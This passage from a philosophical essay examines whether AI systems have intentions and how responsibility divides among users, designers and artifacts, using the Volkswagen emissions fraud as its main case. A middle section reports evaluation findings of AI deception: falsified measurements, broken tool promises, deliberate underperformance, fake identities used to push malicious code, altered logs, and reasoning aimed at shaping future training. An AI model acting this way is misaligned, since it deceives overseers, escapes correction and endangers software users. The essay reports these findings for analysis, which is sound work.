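But Semler argues that two kinds of present system have no mental states, including intentions: large language models, which learn to predict text, and systems trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error to maximize a reward. She reaches this conclusion both on Dennett's view and on the rival theory that mental states are inner representations. She warns that people are quick to see minds in things, and that companies can exploit this when they design chatbots. People also tend to see minds in things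 less as they learn how those things work. They once explained the wind by the intentions of gods, for example, and stopped when they learned some meteorology. The computer scientist John McCarthy noticed in 1979 that attributing mental states to a machine is most useful when we know least about its structure. So if talk of intentions helps us to predict language models today, part of the reason may be that we understand them poorly.

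### A test for intentions

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a more exact standard than usefulness. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to bring about the outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends their growth.

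In the formal version the agent follows a policy *π*, a rule for choosing what to do, and has a utility that measures how good the results are for it. Write E(*π*) for the utility the agent expects from that policy. The agent intends a set of outcomes *Y* if there is an alternative policy *π*′ for which

E(*π*) ≤ E(*π*′ with *Y* fixed as *π* would have made it),

and if no smaller set of outcomes would do. The second requirement keeps out side effects. The full definition also fixes outcomes only in particular circumstances. An algorithm that recommends addictive videos intends its user to watch them, but it does not intend this on the nights when he falls asleep with the app running, because he would then "watch" whatever it recommended.

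Suppose, for example, that the Volkswagen engineers gave a value of 1 to a car that both attracted buyers and passed the test, and 0 to any other result. They could install the cheating software, run the engine in its dirty road mode all the time, or run it in its clean test mode all the time.

| Option | Actual value | Value if passing is guaranteed | Value if an attractive car is guaranteed | Value if pollution is guaranteed |
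|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating software | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Road mode always | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Test mode always | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If a pass had been guaranteed, the engineers could have left the car in road mode and done just as well, so they intended the pass. They also intended the car to be attractive, because if that had been guaranteed, they could have used test mode throughout. But guaranteeing the pollution would not have made either honest option as good as cheating, so the pollution was a side effect, even though they knew about it. Ward and colleagues' definition covers only what lawyers call direct intent. Indirect intent also includes the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends, so it would cover the pollution.

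These calculations use the agent's own beliefs. Ward and colleagues borrow an old philosophical example in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He gets nervous, loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he did not intend this death, because he did not know the pedestrian was his uncle.

Nobody can directly observe an AI system's beliefs, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioral test. The experimenter fixes the outcome in the system's environment and checks whether the system changes its behavior. They prove that this test gives the same result as the belief-based definition for any agent that acts optimally under every such change and switches policy only when it gains by doing so.

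The defeat device would fail the test for intention, because it would still have switched modes on the dynamometer if a corrupt official had guaranteed in advance that the cars would be approved. An AI system that designs software might meet it. If the system wrote a cheating routine when told to get a car through the emissions test, but left the routine out when the car was already certain to pass, it would count as having intended the car to pass.

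Ward and colleagues apply the test to CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. Researchers had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not, by itself, its reason for going there. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, changed course and passed the test. This is hard to reconcile with Johnson's 2006 account, in which designers put the intentionality into an artifact. The designers wanted both agents to collect coins, but the first was disposed to do something else. Designers' intentions may be a poor guide to what a system that learns will pursue.

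The language-model trials are demonstrations on single conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4. In one, a user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended to get him medical attention. In another trial, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped once the user said the word, and kept going if he said "apple" instead. When they added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 steered him toward "monkey" first and then moved on, as one would expect if it intended the means as well as the end.

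A third trial shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, since it stopped helping once he had the knowledge. Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. Perhaps GPT-4 did not register what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it resembled Louis. Or perhaps it understood all along, and the new sentence changed the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. The heart-attack trial has a similar problem, since changing a prompt rarely changes only one thing. News of an ambulance fixes an outcome, but it also changes what good advice would be.

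Ward and colleagues admit that the test may also attribute intentions to a very broad range of systems, and think it more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent. Semler notes that researchers at Google DeepMind, using a related definition of agency, counted even thermostats as agents if one includes the process that created them. Johnson and Verdicchio had complained that nobody explained how computation could produce something equivalent to an intention. The test provides such an explanation by defining an intention as whatever plays a certain part in choosing. If they objected that this measures only "as if" intentions, they would have to say what else an intention needs.

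### Degrees and types of agency

Longin thinks the question of whether AI systems are agents needs more than a simple yes or no. Davidson's narrow notion of agency requires intentionality that arises within the system, and Longin believes no current AI system has it, because programmers or observers supply any meaning its symbols have. The broad notion requires only that a system be distinct from its surroundings and act on them according to some norm or goal. He thinks every AI system meets these conditions, although the researchers who proposed them doubted it. Each notion therefore puts all current AI systems in the same category, so neither can distinguish a humanoid robot from a diagnostic program.

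Longin borrows his middle level from the "minimal theory of mind", which psychologists use to explain how young children and apes cope with other individuals' false beliefs. An agent at this level can link another's movements to a goal. It can act only on objects it has encountered, and it registers where they were and acts as if they were still there. In 2020 he thought few systems could do this unless someone built them for it. His scale is useful for comparing machines, but the middle level measures how well a system tracks the goals of others, which it could do well without having any intentions of its own.

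In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2026) classifies agency by type instead of degree. Agency may be moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. An adult human is the standard example of an individual moral agent, and a corporation is the standard example of collective, legal, non-human agency. Fourie doubts that any AI system is an individual moral agent, because moral agency depends on inner motivation and intention. Individual legal agency for an AI system is also controversial, but it is a separate question, since legislators can give an entity legal powers without deciding whether it has a mind. Johnson and Verdicchio's argument about intentions therefore applies mainly to moral agency.

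Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) make a broader case against AI agency in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*. They argue that even a bacterium is an agent in a basic sense, because it keeps adjusting to its surroundings to survive, whereas current AI systems pursue objectives that people set for them, within limits fixed by their training. In their view, AI systems also lack the autonomy of a mature person, who can set her own goals, choose among worthwhile options, and revise her values after reflection. They compare AI systems to people raised under severe oppression, whose values others have imposed on them.

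The contrast with the bacterium is weaker than it looks, because evolution gave the bacterium its goal and the CoinRun agent learned one that its designers had not set. The GPT-4 trials, in which the model changed its approach within a conversation, are evidence against the claim that language models merely react and cannot adapt to new contexts. The argument about autonomy is stronger, but autonomy requires more than intention. A person raised under oppression may act on values that are not authentically hers, but she still acts intentionally. Some AI systems might therefore have intentions even if none are autonomous.

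### Evidence from current models

Recent models do things we would readily call intentional in a person. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes gave auditors falsified measurements to avoid regulatory violations, which is close to what the Volkswagen engineers did. GPT-5 also broke explicit promises not to use forbidden tools, and it sometimes underperformed on purpose so that nobody would remove its capabilities. Goals that the testers wrote into its instructions strongly influenced how deceptive it was. This is some evidence that the deception served a goal, but also that the goal came from people.

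Fourie cites an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed in August 2026. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's unreleased model Mythos 5 researched the people who maintained a piece of software, created several fake identities and tried to trick a maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Nobody had programmed these steps, and Fourie treats them as anecdotal evidence of instrumental goals, which a system pursues because they help it reach the goal it was given. By Ward and colleagues' definition, the model intended the fake identities if it would not have created them had the maintainer's approval been guaranteed. Establishing that would require running the test again with approval guaranteed.

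The most suggestive evidence comes from *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026). While reading records of standard tests on the language model GLM-5.3, the two Apollo Research researchers noticed that its written reasoning occasionally dealt with how its present actions might affect later training. For example, it reasoned that a bad action now could be reinforced, making similar actions more likely later, or it considered what kind of agent it wanted to be and took this into account in deciding what to do. The researchers had not tried to elicit such reasoning, and the test environments did not mention training or future models.

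They call this "update-aware reasoning" and worry that a model with bad goals could use it to behave well during training, keep those goals and pursue them afterward. In the cases they found, GLM-5.3 appeared to believe that its developers wanted it to have the goals it was protecting.

This is closer to Johnson's first condition than anything a defeat device does. The text contains beliefs about how training works, a preference about future behavior, and a conclusion about how to act. But Johnson's third condition requires the inner state to *cause* the outward event, and a written intention might have little to do with what the model then does. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of reward-seeking and "metagaming", or reasoning about how the test or training works, during reinforcement learning. OpenAI found that such reasoning could become so elaborate that it was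 hard to tell whether a model thought it was in training.

The habit's origin does not settle whether the model has intentions, since human intentions have causes too. Following Ward and colleagues' approach, testers could convince the model that nothing it did in a session would affect its training. If it then acted differently, that would be evidence that it had been acting to shape its future behavior. If it kept writing the same reasoning and acted the same way, the reasoning probably had no effect on its actions.

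Under Johnson and Verdicchio's argument, no experimental result could show that a system has intentions, because they infer that it lacks them from the fact that it is software. This puts GLM-5.3 in the same category as an alarm clock, that of things with only "causal agency". Someone investigating an accident needs to know whether a system would have found another way to the same result if its first method had been blocked, and she cannot learn this from the category.

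### Intentions, consciousness and moral agency

People resist the idea that machines can have intentions partly because they treat intention, consciousness and moral agency as a single thing. Having an intention means being set on bringing something about, while being conscious means having experiences. A moral agent is bound by moral requirements, and others can hold it responsible for violating them.

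A bear that steals food from campers is conscious and acts with a purpose, as Formosa and colleagues point out, but we do not blame it for theft. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, explains that Dennett similarly thought a moral agent must be an intentional system, but that being one is not enough. Spiegel suggests that, on this view, AI systems might have a status like that of infants and complex animals.

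Intentions may also exist without consciousness. According to Fourie, the philosopher Christian List counts anything as an intentional agent if it represents how things are and how it would like them to be, and can act on both. He thinks firms, courts and governments qualify. If he is right, Volkswagen itself had intentions, although the company felt nothing. The philosopher Manuel Velasquez objected in 2003 that only individual people have real intentions and that groups have them in an "as if" sense. Johnson and Verdicchio later said the same about machines.

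Johnson and Verdicchio speak of a chasm between computational artifacts and *sentient* beings, that is, beings that can feel. Software may have no feelings, but this would show that it has no intentions only if intentions require feelings, and Johnson and Verdicchio give no argument that they do.

Semler argues that even moral agency does not require conscious experience. She also distinguishes being able to act wrongly from being responsible for it, so a machine might in principle do wrong without being to blame. Formosa and colleagues allow that a future machine without consciousness might have a limited form of moral agency if it could weigh moral considerations in a wide range of new situations. Since it would have no experiences, they suggest, we could not owe it anything or wrong it. The traditional view rules out such an agent because it holds that moral deliberation itself must be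 conscious.

A system would therefore need much more than intentions to be open to blame. Semler thinks it would have to understand moral reasons and respond to them, and that present systems are far from doing so. Johnson and Verdicchio could accept that GLM-5.3 has intentions of some kind and still hold only humans responsible for what it does, just as we can ask who left the food out even if we accept that the bear meant to take it.

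## Triadic agency: user, designer and artifact acting together

Johnson and Verdicchio introduced triadic agency to describe how people and technology reach a goal together. A user wants something and delegates the task of achieving it to a designer, who accepts the task and creates an artifact to accomplish it. Both people act intentionally, because the user delegates in order to reach the goal and the designer, by accepting the task, comes to intend it too. Both also have causal efficacy, and the artifact adds further causal efficacy that the goal requires.

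In a footnote, Johnson and Verdicchio define users as the individuals or groups who commission the development and deployment of an artifact for their own purposes. They call them "commissioning users" to distinguish them from end users, whom software engineers normally mean by "users". A hospital that orders a scheduling program is its commissioning user, and the nurse who enters appointments is an end user. The same person can be both, as when someone hires a carpenter to build a desk for her own use.

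### Managers, engineers and the defeat device

In the Volkswagen case, the user is top management, which represents the company. The engineers are the designers and the defeat device is the artifact. The drivers are end users, so they are not part of the triad.

Johnson and Verdicchio first say that management wanted a car that would meet the EPA's standards and perform well, but later in the same paragraph they say the goal was to pass the EPA's test and perform well. An engine that complied with the standards could have achieved both goals, but the defeat device achieved only the second. The software therefore did what management asked if management wanted only to pass the test, but if management wanted a clean car, the engineers replaced that goal with an easier one. An investigator needs to know what the goal was before she can apply the triad, and in this case the parties disputed it.

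The triad also rests on the assumption that the user chooses the goal and the designer chooses the means. Delegation often works this way, which is useful because the user doesn't need to know how to do the job. But according to the statement of facts in Volkswagen's plea agreement, the head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand learned what the software was for and approved it. From then on he was choosing the means along with his engineers. A manager who has approved a method can't defend himself by saying that he only set a target, so the investigator also has to find out how much the user knew about the designer's plan.

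### Why Johnson and Verdicchio wanted a third kind of agency

Causal agency covers what the defeat device did to the engine, and intentional agency covers what the managers and engineers wanted and did. Johnson and Verdicchio argue that adding the two together would still leave out how the device and the people affected each other. The device made the fraud possible, and in their view it also helped shape the engineers' intentions.

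They give this claim only a sentence, but the record supports it. The device could not have influenced the original decision to build it, because it did not yet exist. But Audi already had similar software, which Volkswagen's engineers were discussing by email in May 2006. Having that example made cheating a practical option. Once the device was finished, it influenced the engineers' later plans. When they suspected that customers' cars were getting stuck in test mode, they decided to add the check on the steering wheel.

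Still, none of these steps requires a third kind of agency. Audi's software helped cause the engineers' intention, which in turn helped cause Volkswagen's software. The triad adds delegation, which connects managers to code they did not write. A list of causes and intentions would not show that the engineers were working on someone else's behalf.

### Computers as surrogate agents

Johnson had been interested for years in people who act on behalf of others. In *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, she and Powers discussed people who do this in a recognized role, such as lawyers, stockbrokers and performers' managers. Most of the debate about whether computers could be moral agents had instead assumed an agent who pursues her own interests within moral limits. A "surrogate agent" pursues her client's interests, and her own interest is in doing the job. A computer program is similar in some respects,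 because someone runs it to get a result he wants, gives it information and expects it to stay within certain limits.

The analogy also shows what people lose when a program replaces a human surrogate. A client can sue a stockbroker who is not diligent enough or exceeds her authority, and a court can find her liable. Johnson and Powers suggest developing similar standards for computer agents, perhaps before putting them into operation. Human surrogates are also often responsible for gathering information and keeping it up to date, but whether a computer agent has adequate information seems to depend on its program and the person it serves.

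Johnson and Powers also ask how far a surrogate may go to carry out a client's wishes, and whether acting for a client absolves the surrogate of moral responsibility. The same questions apply to Volkswagen's engineers. According to the 2018 paper, working for someone else is not in itself an excuse, because designers who accept a task intend to complete it and can be responsible for what they create.

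### From the 2006 triad to the 2018 triad

In 2006 Johnson described the designer, the artifact and the user as a "triad of intentionality". In *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, Tollon traces the idea to a 2005 paper by Johnson and Powers, who called it "Technological Moral Action". In the 2006 paper Johnson compared an artifact to a prosthetic, because people could not act as they do without it. The artifact would not exist in its present form without its designer. Johnson thought moral evaluation should cover all three.

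Johnson's example of the landmine that kills a child years after a battle shows how this works when the people involved are far away. The mine explodes without human help, but she refuses to call it autonomous, since people designed it to work independently and chose where to put it. She says the same about the program that plants worms in other people's computers. She concludes that its designer, the program and its user "acted as one".

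The 2006 and 2018 triads define the user differently. In 2006, the user was whoever put a finished artifact to use, such as a soldier laying a mine or someone typing words into a search engine. Under the 2018 definition, the user in the minefield example would be the army that ordered the mines and sent soldiers to lay them, and the individual soldiers would not be part of the triad. Applying the 2006 definition to Volkswagen would make the driver the user and leave out top management.

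Johnson and Verdicchio do not discuss this change. It makes sense for the emissions fraud, in which the wrongdoing began with what managers asked for and the drivers knew nothing about it. It works less well when someone misuses a sound artifact, because the triad would then direct attention to the people who ordered and built the artifact rather than to the user.

### Three roles for artifacts

In 2014, Johnson and Merel Noorman further developed the idea of acting for others. As Tollon explains, they described three ways in which an artifact might count as an agent. First, it might simply have effects in combination with people, like the system that controls a spacecraft's orientation. Second, it might act on someone's behalf, like the trading platforms that have replaced the stockbrokers investors used to telephone. Third, it might be autonomous.

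Johnson and Noorman separate two meanings of "autonomous". Engineers call a system autonomous if it works without human control. In moral philosophy, an autonomous being chooses freely how to act, and Johnson and Noorman reserve this kind of autonomy for humans. They do not regard a traffic light and an officer directing traffic as morally interchangeable, even though both do the same job.

Tollon accepts the first two roles and objects to both meanings of the third. His objection to the engineering meaning draws on Richard Alterman, who distinguished getting a system ready from running it. When a running system hits an error, people have to take it back and fix it, so the two stages alternate. Any intelligence the system shows is therefore largely produced jointly by people and the machine, and Tollon concludes that designers should not describe their systems as autonomous.

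This conclusion is too strong. Engineers call a system autonomous because of what it does while it is running, and repairing it later does not mean having controlled it then. But the point about joint work fits the triad well, since it gives us reason to consider the designer's role even when nobody is supervising the system.

Tollon's other objection is that Johnson's moral meaning of autonomy depends on a disputed theory of human free will. He mentions less ambitious accounts, such as the ability to govern oneself or to act without coercion. He also wants to keep autonomy separate from responsibility. In his example, a military drone flies itself to a location a human programmed and strikes civilians instead of terrorists. The drone is autonomous in the engineering sense, but the harm is due to human error.

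Johnson could accept what Tollon says about the drone. The objection about free will is more serious, but it does not affect the 2018 paper, which restricts responsibility to humans because being held responsible motivates people to behave well. Verdicchio has since moved further from Johnson's original position. Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, accept that factors outside our control cause our choices, but argue that people can still be responsible. They define moral agency as a normal ability to deliberate, combined with an awareness that one's decisions are one's own. In their view, AI systems lack this awareness, so blaming one would communicate nothing to society.

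Johnson and Verdicchio argued in 2018 that intentions are not computational. Their article *Ethical AI Is Not about AI* (2023) asks whether ethics is computational and questions the idea that "ethics" plus "AI" equals "ethical AI". It considers whether social conventions and practices could unite ethics and AI. This recalls Johnson's 2006 position that computer systems have meaning only within the social practices of the people who make and use them.

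### Floridi and Sanders: moral agents without minds

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders define agency so that we can discuss the good and evil machines do without first settling whether machines have minds. An agent must be interactive (it responds to a stimulus by changing its state), autonomous (it can also change its state without a stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes). It need not have free will or mental states, or be responsible for anything. They model morality as a threshold on what an observer can measure. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any of them violates it.

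Whether something is an agent depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning the set of features under consideration. Fritz and colleagues illustrate this with a program that rates job applications. The program looks interactive, autonomous and adaptable to someone who sees only the applications going in and the ratings coming out, but someone who can see the algorithm might disagree.

The defeat device is interactive because it responded to signs of a test. A regulator who measured the exhaust but could not see the sensor readings might have thought the engine changed modes by itself, and so taken it to be autonomous. An engineer reading the code would see that each change followed from an input, and that the software did not rewrite its own rules, since Volkswagen's engineers had to do that when they added the steering-wheel check. At her level of abstraction, the device is not an agent.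 An AI system that learned to cheat by itself would more plausibly count as one. The threshold is easy to set in either case, because the law already limits emissions of nitrogen oxides.

Floridi and Sanders call such an agent "accountable", meaning that people can modify, disconnect or delete it. They do not blame it, because they too think that responsibility requires intentions. As Fritz and colleagues explain, Floridi thinks that traditional ethics places too heavy a burden on humans, since neither designers nor users can foresee everything a learning system will do.

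Fritz and colleagues reply that we can reprogram a faulty system or switch it off without calling it a moral agent. An avalanche or a rabid dog can also cause great suffering, but nobody calls either one "moral" in that sense. They also fear that if we call a system a moral agent, the people responsible will escape responsibility too early. That danger is real, but it does not follow from the definition, because an investigator can still choose a level of abstraction that includes people's intentions and ask what the managers knew. Floridi and Sanders present their approach as a complement to the traditional one.

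Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, answer Floridi and Sanders by comparing the user's view of an agent with the designer's. They imagine an agent controlled by a table. If nothing can modify the table, they argue, anyone who takes the designer's view can see that the agent lacks moral agency, and its designer is fully responsible for what it does. This seems right about the defeat device's software, but it assigns all the responsibility to the engineers, whereas the triad also draws attention to the managers who gave them the task.

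Véliz, in *Moral zombies*, denies that algorithms can even be accountable. She calls them functional moral zombies, after the imaginary creature in philosophy that is physically identical to a conscious person but has no experiences. She argues that algorithms lack moral understanding because they are not sentient, and so cannot be autonomous or accountable. Part of this disagreement is about what "accountable" means. A program can be accountable without feelings if the word only means that people may delete it, but deleting a program does not make it accountable in the sense of being able to answer for its conduct.

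Floridi and Sanders have an advantage when the wrongdoer is an organization. They allow organizations to be moral agents, so they can say directly that Volkswagen did wrong. Johnson and Verdicchio let top management stand in for the company.

### Verbeek's composite moral agency

The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek connects people and artifacts more closely than Johnson and Verdicchio do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* reports that he calls technological artifacts "active mediators" because they help shape what people perceive and do. Fritz and colleagues explain that he regards moral decisions as joint products of humans and technology. In his view, moral agency is "composite", and no person or thing has it alone.

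Volkswagen's software affected regulators' perception by making the engine appear clean, and they approved the car on that basis. Programmable engine controls plausibly also changed what the engineers recognized as a solution. On Verbeek's view, the engineers and the technology around them would have jointly produced the decision to cheat. Johnson and Verdicchio agree that the device influenced the engineers' intentions, but they treat those intentions as the engineers' own.

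Introna (2014), in *Towards a post-human intra-actional account of sociomaterial agency (and morality)*, describes the same division more generally. He classes Johnson's account as human-centered, with people and artifacts interacting, and contrasts it with "co-constitutive" accounts, which treat the social and the technical as inseparable from the start. On these accounts, agency results from the relationship between the two and does not belong to either one.

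Verbeek still thinks people can be responsible. He assigns a great deal of responsibility to designers, because designing technology also shapes the lives of the people who use it. Fritz and colleagues doubt that his account supports this. They see no way to attribute intention and freedom to any individual if both emerge only from the whole arrangement. They also find the account circular, because the interaction has to begin with people who can already reflect and decide.

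This mattered in the Braunschweig case, where the court convicted each manager of fraud from the time he knew about the software and so had to decide what each man knew. Verbeek could reply that, as he says himself, technology influences people without determining what they do, so each person is still responsible for something. That reply is reasonable, but it brings his position much closer to Johnson's. He could keep the insight that technology changes how people see their options, but the claim that nobody has moral agency alone would be of little use in assigning blame.

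### Where three roles are too few

The four men convicted in Braunschweig are hard to place in the triad. Jens Hadler, for instance, led diesel-engine development in a very hierarchical company. He was a designer in relation to his superiors, because he had to deliver an engine that met their goals, but he was also a user in relation to the engineers below him, because he passed those goals on to them. "User" and "designer" therefore describe a person's position in a particular act of delegation. Johnson and Verdicchio can account for this by linking several triads together, but an investigator still has to identify each act of delegation first.

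Some Volkswagen employees helped keep the fraud going by telling customers and regulators that the software update was an improvement. They neither delegated nor designed anything, and the triad has no role for people who conceal what an artifact does.

A component supplier, such as Bosch, which supplied the engine control units in Volkswagen's diesel cars, may not count as a designer in the triad. A supplier that builds a part for many customers has designed something, but a designer in the triad must also accept the user's goal. Whether the supplier did so depends on what it knew about the customer's plans, which inspecting the part will not reveal.

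Volkswagen's drivers were deceived, so an analysis of responsibility loses little by leaving them out, but in other cases the end user matters much more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a computer-controlled radiation machine called the Therac-25 massively overdosed six patients over two years in the 1980s, contributing to three of their deaths. The causes included software errors, inadequate testing, a badly designed interface and poor follow-up of accident reports. One operator had become so used to cryptic error messages, most of them unrelated to patient safety, that she tended to ignore them. She therefore failed to notice when the machine was set to give an overdose.

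A triad made up of the manufacturer's managers, its engineers and the machine would leave out this operator. She may deserve little blame, since she had learned from the design to ignore warnings, but an investigator would have to examine her role to find that out. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analyzed the accidents, concluded that it was hard to blame any single person, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of "many hands".

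Machine learning adds still more hands. Fritz and colleagues list eight candidates for responsibility when such a system harms someone:

- the AI system itself
- the users, who may have to work with a system they do not understand
- the managers who decided to use it
- the organization
- the data scientists
- the people who provided the training data, often without knowing it
- the software engineers
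- the developers of the general-purpose algorithms

Fritz and colleagues apply the triad to a system that Amazon developed to rate job applicants, which penalized résumés containing the word "women's" and downgraded graduates of two all-women's colleges. They treat the human resources department as the user, the project team as the designer and the program as the artifact. This gives most of the eight candidates a role, with the data scientists, engineers and perhaps the algorithm developers sharing the designer's, but it leaves out the people behind the training data. If a system learns from past hiring decisions, the managers who made those decisions helped determine what it does, although they never commissioned it or agreed to build it.

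### The network around a diagnostic system

Verdicchio and Perin give a more detailed example of the same difficulty. They consider a system that examines brain scans for malformations of the corpus callosum, the tissue that connects the two halves of the brain. A machine scans the patient, and standard software removes noise from the image. The system scales the image to match an average brain from an atlas and measures features such as area and thickness. It then compares the measurements with those of earlier patients whom doctors had classified as healthy or not.

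Verdicchio and Perin show that each party in the network could cause a missed diagnosis of the patient's malformation. They then add two more parties for deep learning, in which a neural network learns from classified images without anyone specifying which features to measure.

| Party | How the diagnosis could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Company that supplied the scanner | A fault keeps the malformation out of the image |
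| Company that supplied the image-processing software | A fault removes the malformation from the image |
| Managers of the brain atlas and the hospitals that contributed data | Scaling the image to the average brain hides the malformation |
| Researchers who chose what to measure | The malformation affects a feature that they left out |
| Programmers of the classifier | A software fault makes the system classify the image as healthy |
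| Clinician | She wrongly overrules the system and decides that the patient is healthy |
| People who chose the neural network's settings | The settings make it classify the image as healthy |
| People who provided the training data | The data contained no examples of the relevant pattern |

Trying to make the system easier to understand can create another source of error. Some tools highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the result. If a tool highlights the wrong area, the clinician may overlook the one that matters.

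Most of these parties designed something, but they did not all accept the same goal from the same user. The scanner's manufacturer, for example, may never have heard of the diagnostic project. Verdicchio and Perin criticize another proposal that divides liability between "clinician" and "AI developer" according to the level of automation, because far more parties are involved. The same criticism applies to a triad with one user and one designer, a model Verdicchio helped to create.

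Verdicchio and Perin propose dividing responsibility within the network by a "principle of confidence". People in a shared activity, such as drivers on a road, may assume that the others are doing their duty unless there are clear signs otherwise. A doctor may therefore rely on a system whose designers have certified its quality, but she has a duty to check it if its results suddenly differ from what she is used to. Verdicchio and Perin admit that this presupposes normally reliable systems, which may be premature. They think it would be imprudent to rely on a system too opaque for the doctor to follow how it reached a result, and that she may then have to make her own diagnosis.

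The principle, unlike the triad, shows when trust was justified in the Volkswagen case. Regulators could reasonably trust the company's test results until road measurements gave them grounds for doubt. An engineer who had heard what the software was for could no longer assume that his superiors were acting lawfully.

### A heuristic or a theory of agency?

Johnson and Verdicchio call triadic agency a heuristic, a practical aid for tracing responsibility when technology causes harm. But they also conclude that the agency behind technological outcomes is "neither singular nor exclusively human", which sounds like a claim about what agency is.

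A theory of triadic agency would have to explain what makes a user, a designer and an artifact parts of a single agency instead of three separate causes. A shared goal could explain this for Volkswagen's managers and engineers, but not for a hospital and a scanner manufacturer that has never heard of the hospital's project. Johnson and Verdicchio choose these three parts because they consider them the most powerful agents in such events and because users and designers matter to questions of responsibility, but neither reason shows that there must be exactly three.

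These problems are less serious if the triad is used as a heuristic. Johnson and Verdicchio allow several people to fill each role, and an investigator can add a party who does not fit. The triad still gives her a sensible order of questions: who wanted the result, who agreed to produce it, and what the artifact did. This makes it harder to claim that a system is too complex for any human to be responsible, an excuse that Johnson and Verdicchio particularly want to exclude. Brey's structural ethics sets no limit on the factors to consider, so it leaves out fewer contributors but gives less guidance on where to begin.

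People may stop looking for responsible parties once they have filled in a short checklist. In their own analysis of Volkswagen, Johnson and Verdicchio assigned one role to top management and another to the engineers, and did not look for anyone in between. They therefore left out the supervisors who, according to the company's plea agreement, approved the defeat device.

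## How malice, recklessness and negligence bear on responsibility

An investigator who has identified the supervisors behind the defeat device still has to decide what each is to blame for. Johnson and Verdicchio say this depends on people's states of mind. They mention malice, negligence and strict liability but do not define them. Criminal lawyers have had to define these terms carefully because a prison sentence can depend on the difference.

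### Four culpable states of mind

The clearest definitions are in the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute, an organization of judges, lawyers and law professors, published in 1962 as a pattern for US states to follow. Under the Code, a person normally commits a crime only if he had a culpable state of mind toward every important part of it, such as the result he caused. There are four such states:

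- He acts *purposely* if he is consciously trying to bring the result about.
- He acts *knowingly* if he is aware that the result is practically certain to follow, whether or not he wants it.
- He acts *recklessly* if he is aware of a serious and unjustified risk of the result and goes ahead anyway.
- He acts *negligently* if he is unaware of such a risk but ought to be aware of it.

A reckless person sees the risk that a negligent person misses. Either is criminal only if the person fell far below the standard we expect of others in his situation. Outside criminal law, negligence usually requires only a failure to take the care that a reasonable person in that position would have taken.

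Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* ranks four mental states from purpose, the most culpable, down to negligence. It also says the Code recommends that legislatures drop older words such as "maliciously", which have no fixed meaning. Johnson and Verdicchio's "malicious intent" is best understood as wrongful purpose. A surgeon cuts her patient on purpose but without malice, because she is trying to heal him, whereas an engineer who writes software to deceive a regulator has a wrongful purpose.

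If a criminal statute does not specify a state of mind, the Code requires at least recklessness, so a legislature that wants to punish negligence must say so. This rule reflects a doubt, shared by some philosophers, about punishing people for risks they never noticed.

Strict liability requires none of the four states. The Code allows it for minor violations, and for offenses under other statutes if the legislature plainly intended it. Johnson and Verdicchio list being "strictly liable" among the outcomes that would depend on the managers' intentions, but it is the only one on the list that does not. Strict liability can settle who has to pay for a harm without showing that anyone deserves blame.

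### One device, seven versions of the story

Suppose that the software, the cars and the exhaust stay the same, and only what people had in mind changes.

| Management | Engineers | Who is to blame for misleading the regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for software that recognizes the test | Write it for that purpose | Both, for malice |
| Sets a demanding target, checks progress properly and sees no sign of cheating | Cheat and hide it | The engineers, for malice |
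| Thinks the good test results are probably fake, and asks not to hear the details | Cheat | The engineers, for malice; management, as if it had known |
| Hears early on that an honest engine will miss the target, realizes that the staff may cheat, and keeps the target | Cheat | The engineers, for malice; management, for recklessness |
| Hears the same warning but never thinks of cheating, as a reasonable manager would have | Cheat | The engineers, for malice; management, for negligence |
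| Wants to cheat, and tells the engineers that the function is a diagnostic tool for repair shops | Believe this | Management, for malice; the engineers, for negligence at most |
| Wants an honest car | Leave some laboratory code in the finished software by accident, despite careful checks | Nobody, though strict liability may still make the company pay |

On Chockler and Halpern's measure of causation, management's goal, the engineers' code and the software would each score 1 in all seven versions, so the differences in blame come entirely from what people wanted, knew and overlooked.

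A manager who asks not to hear the details may still count as knowing them. Under the Code, someone who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless he actually believes that it does not. This rule applies to existing facts, such as whether the software already contains a cheat. If a manager keeps an impossible target before anyone has written the software, there is no cheat yet for him to know about. He is reckless instead, because he is taking a risk on what his staff will do.

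Conditional purposes also count as purposes. If management told the engineers to cheat only if they could not meet the limits honestly, it still had the purpose of cheating.

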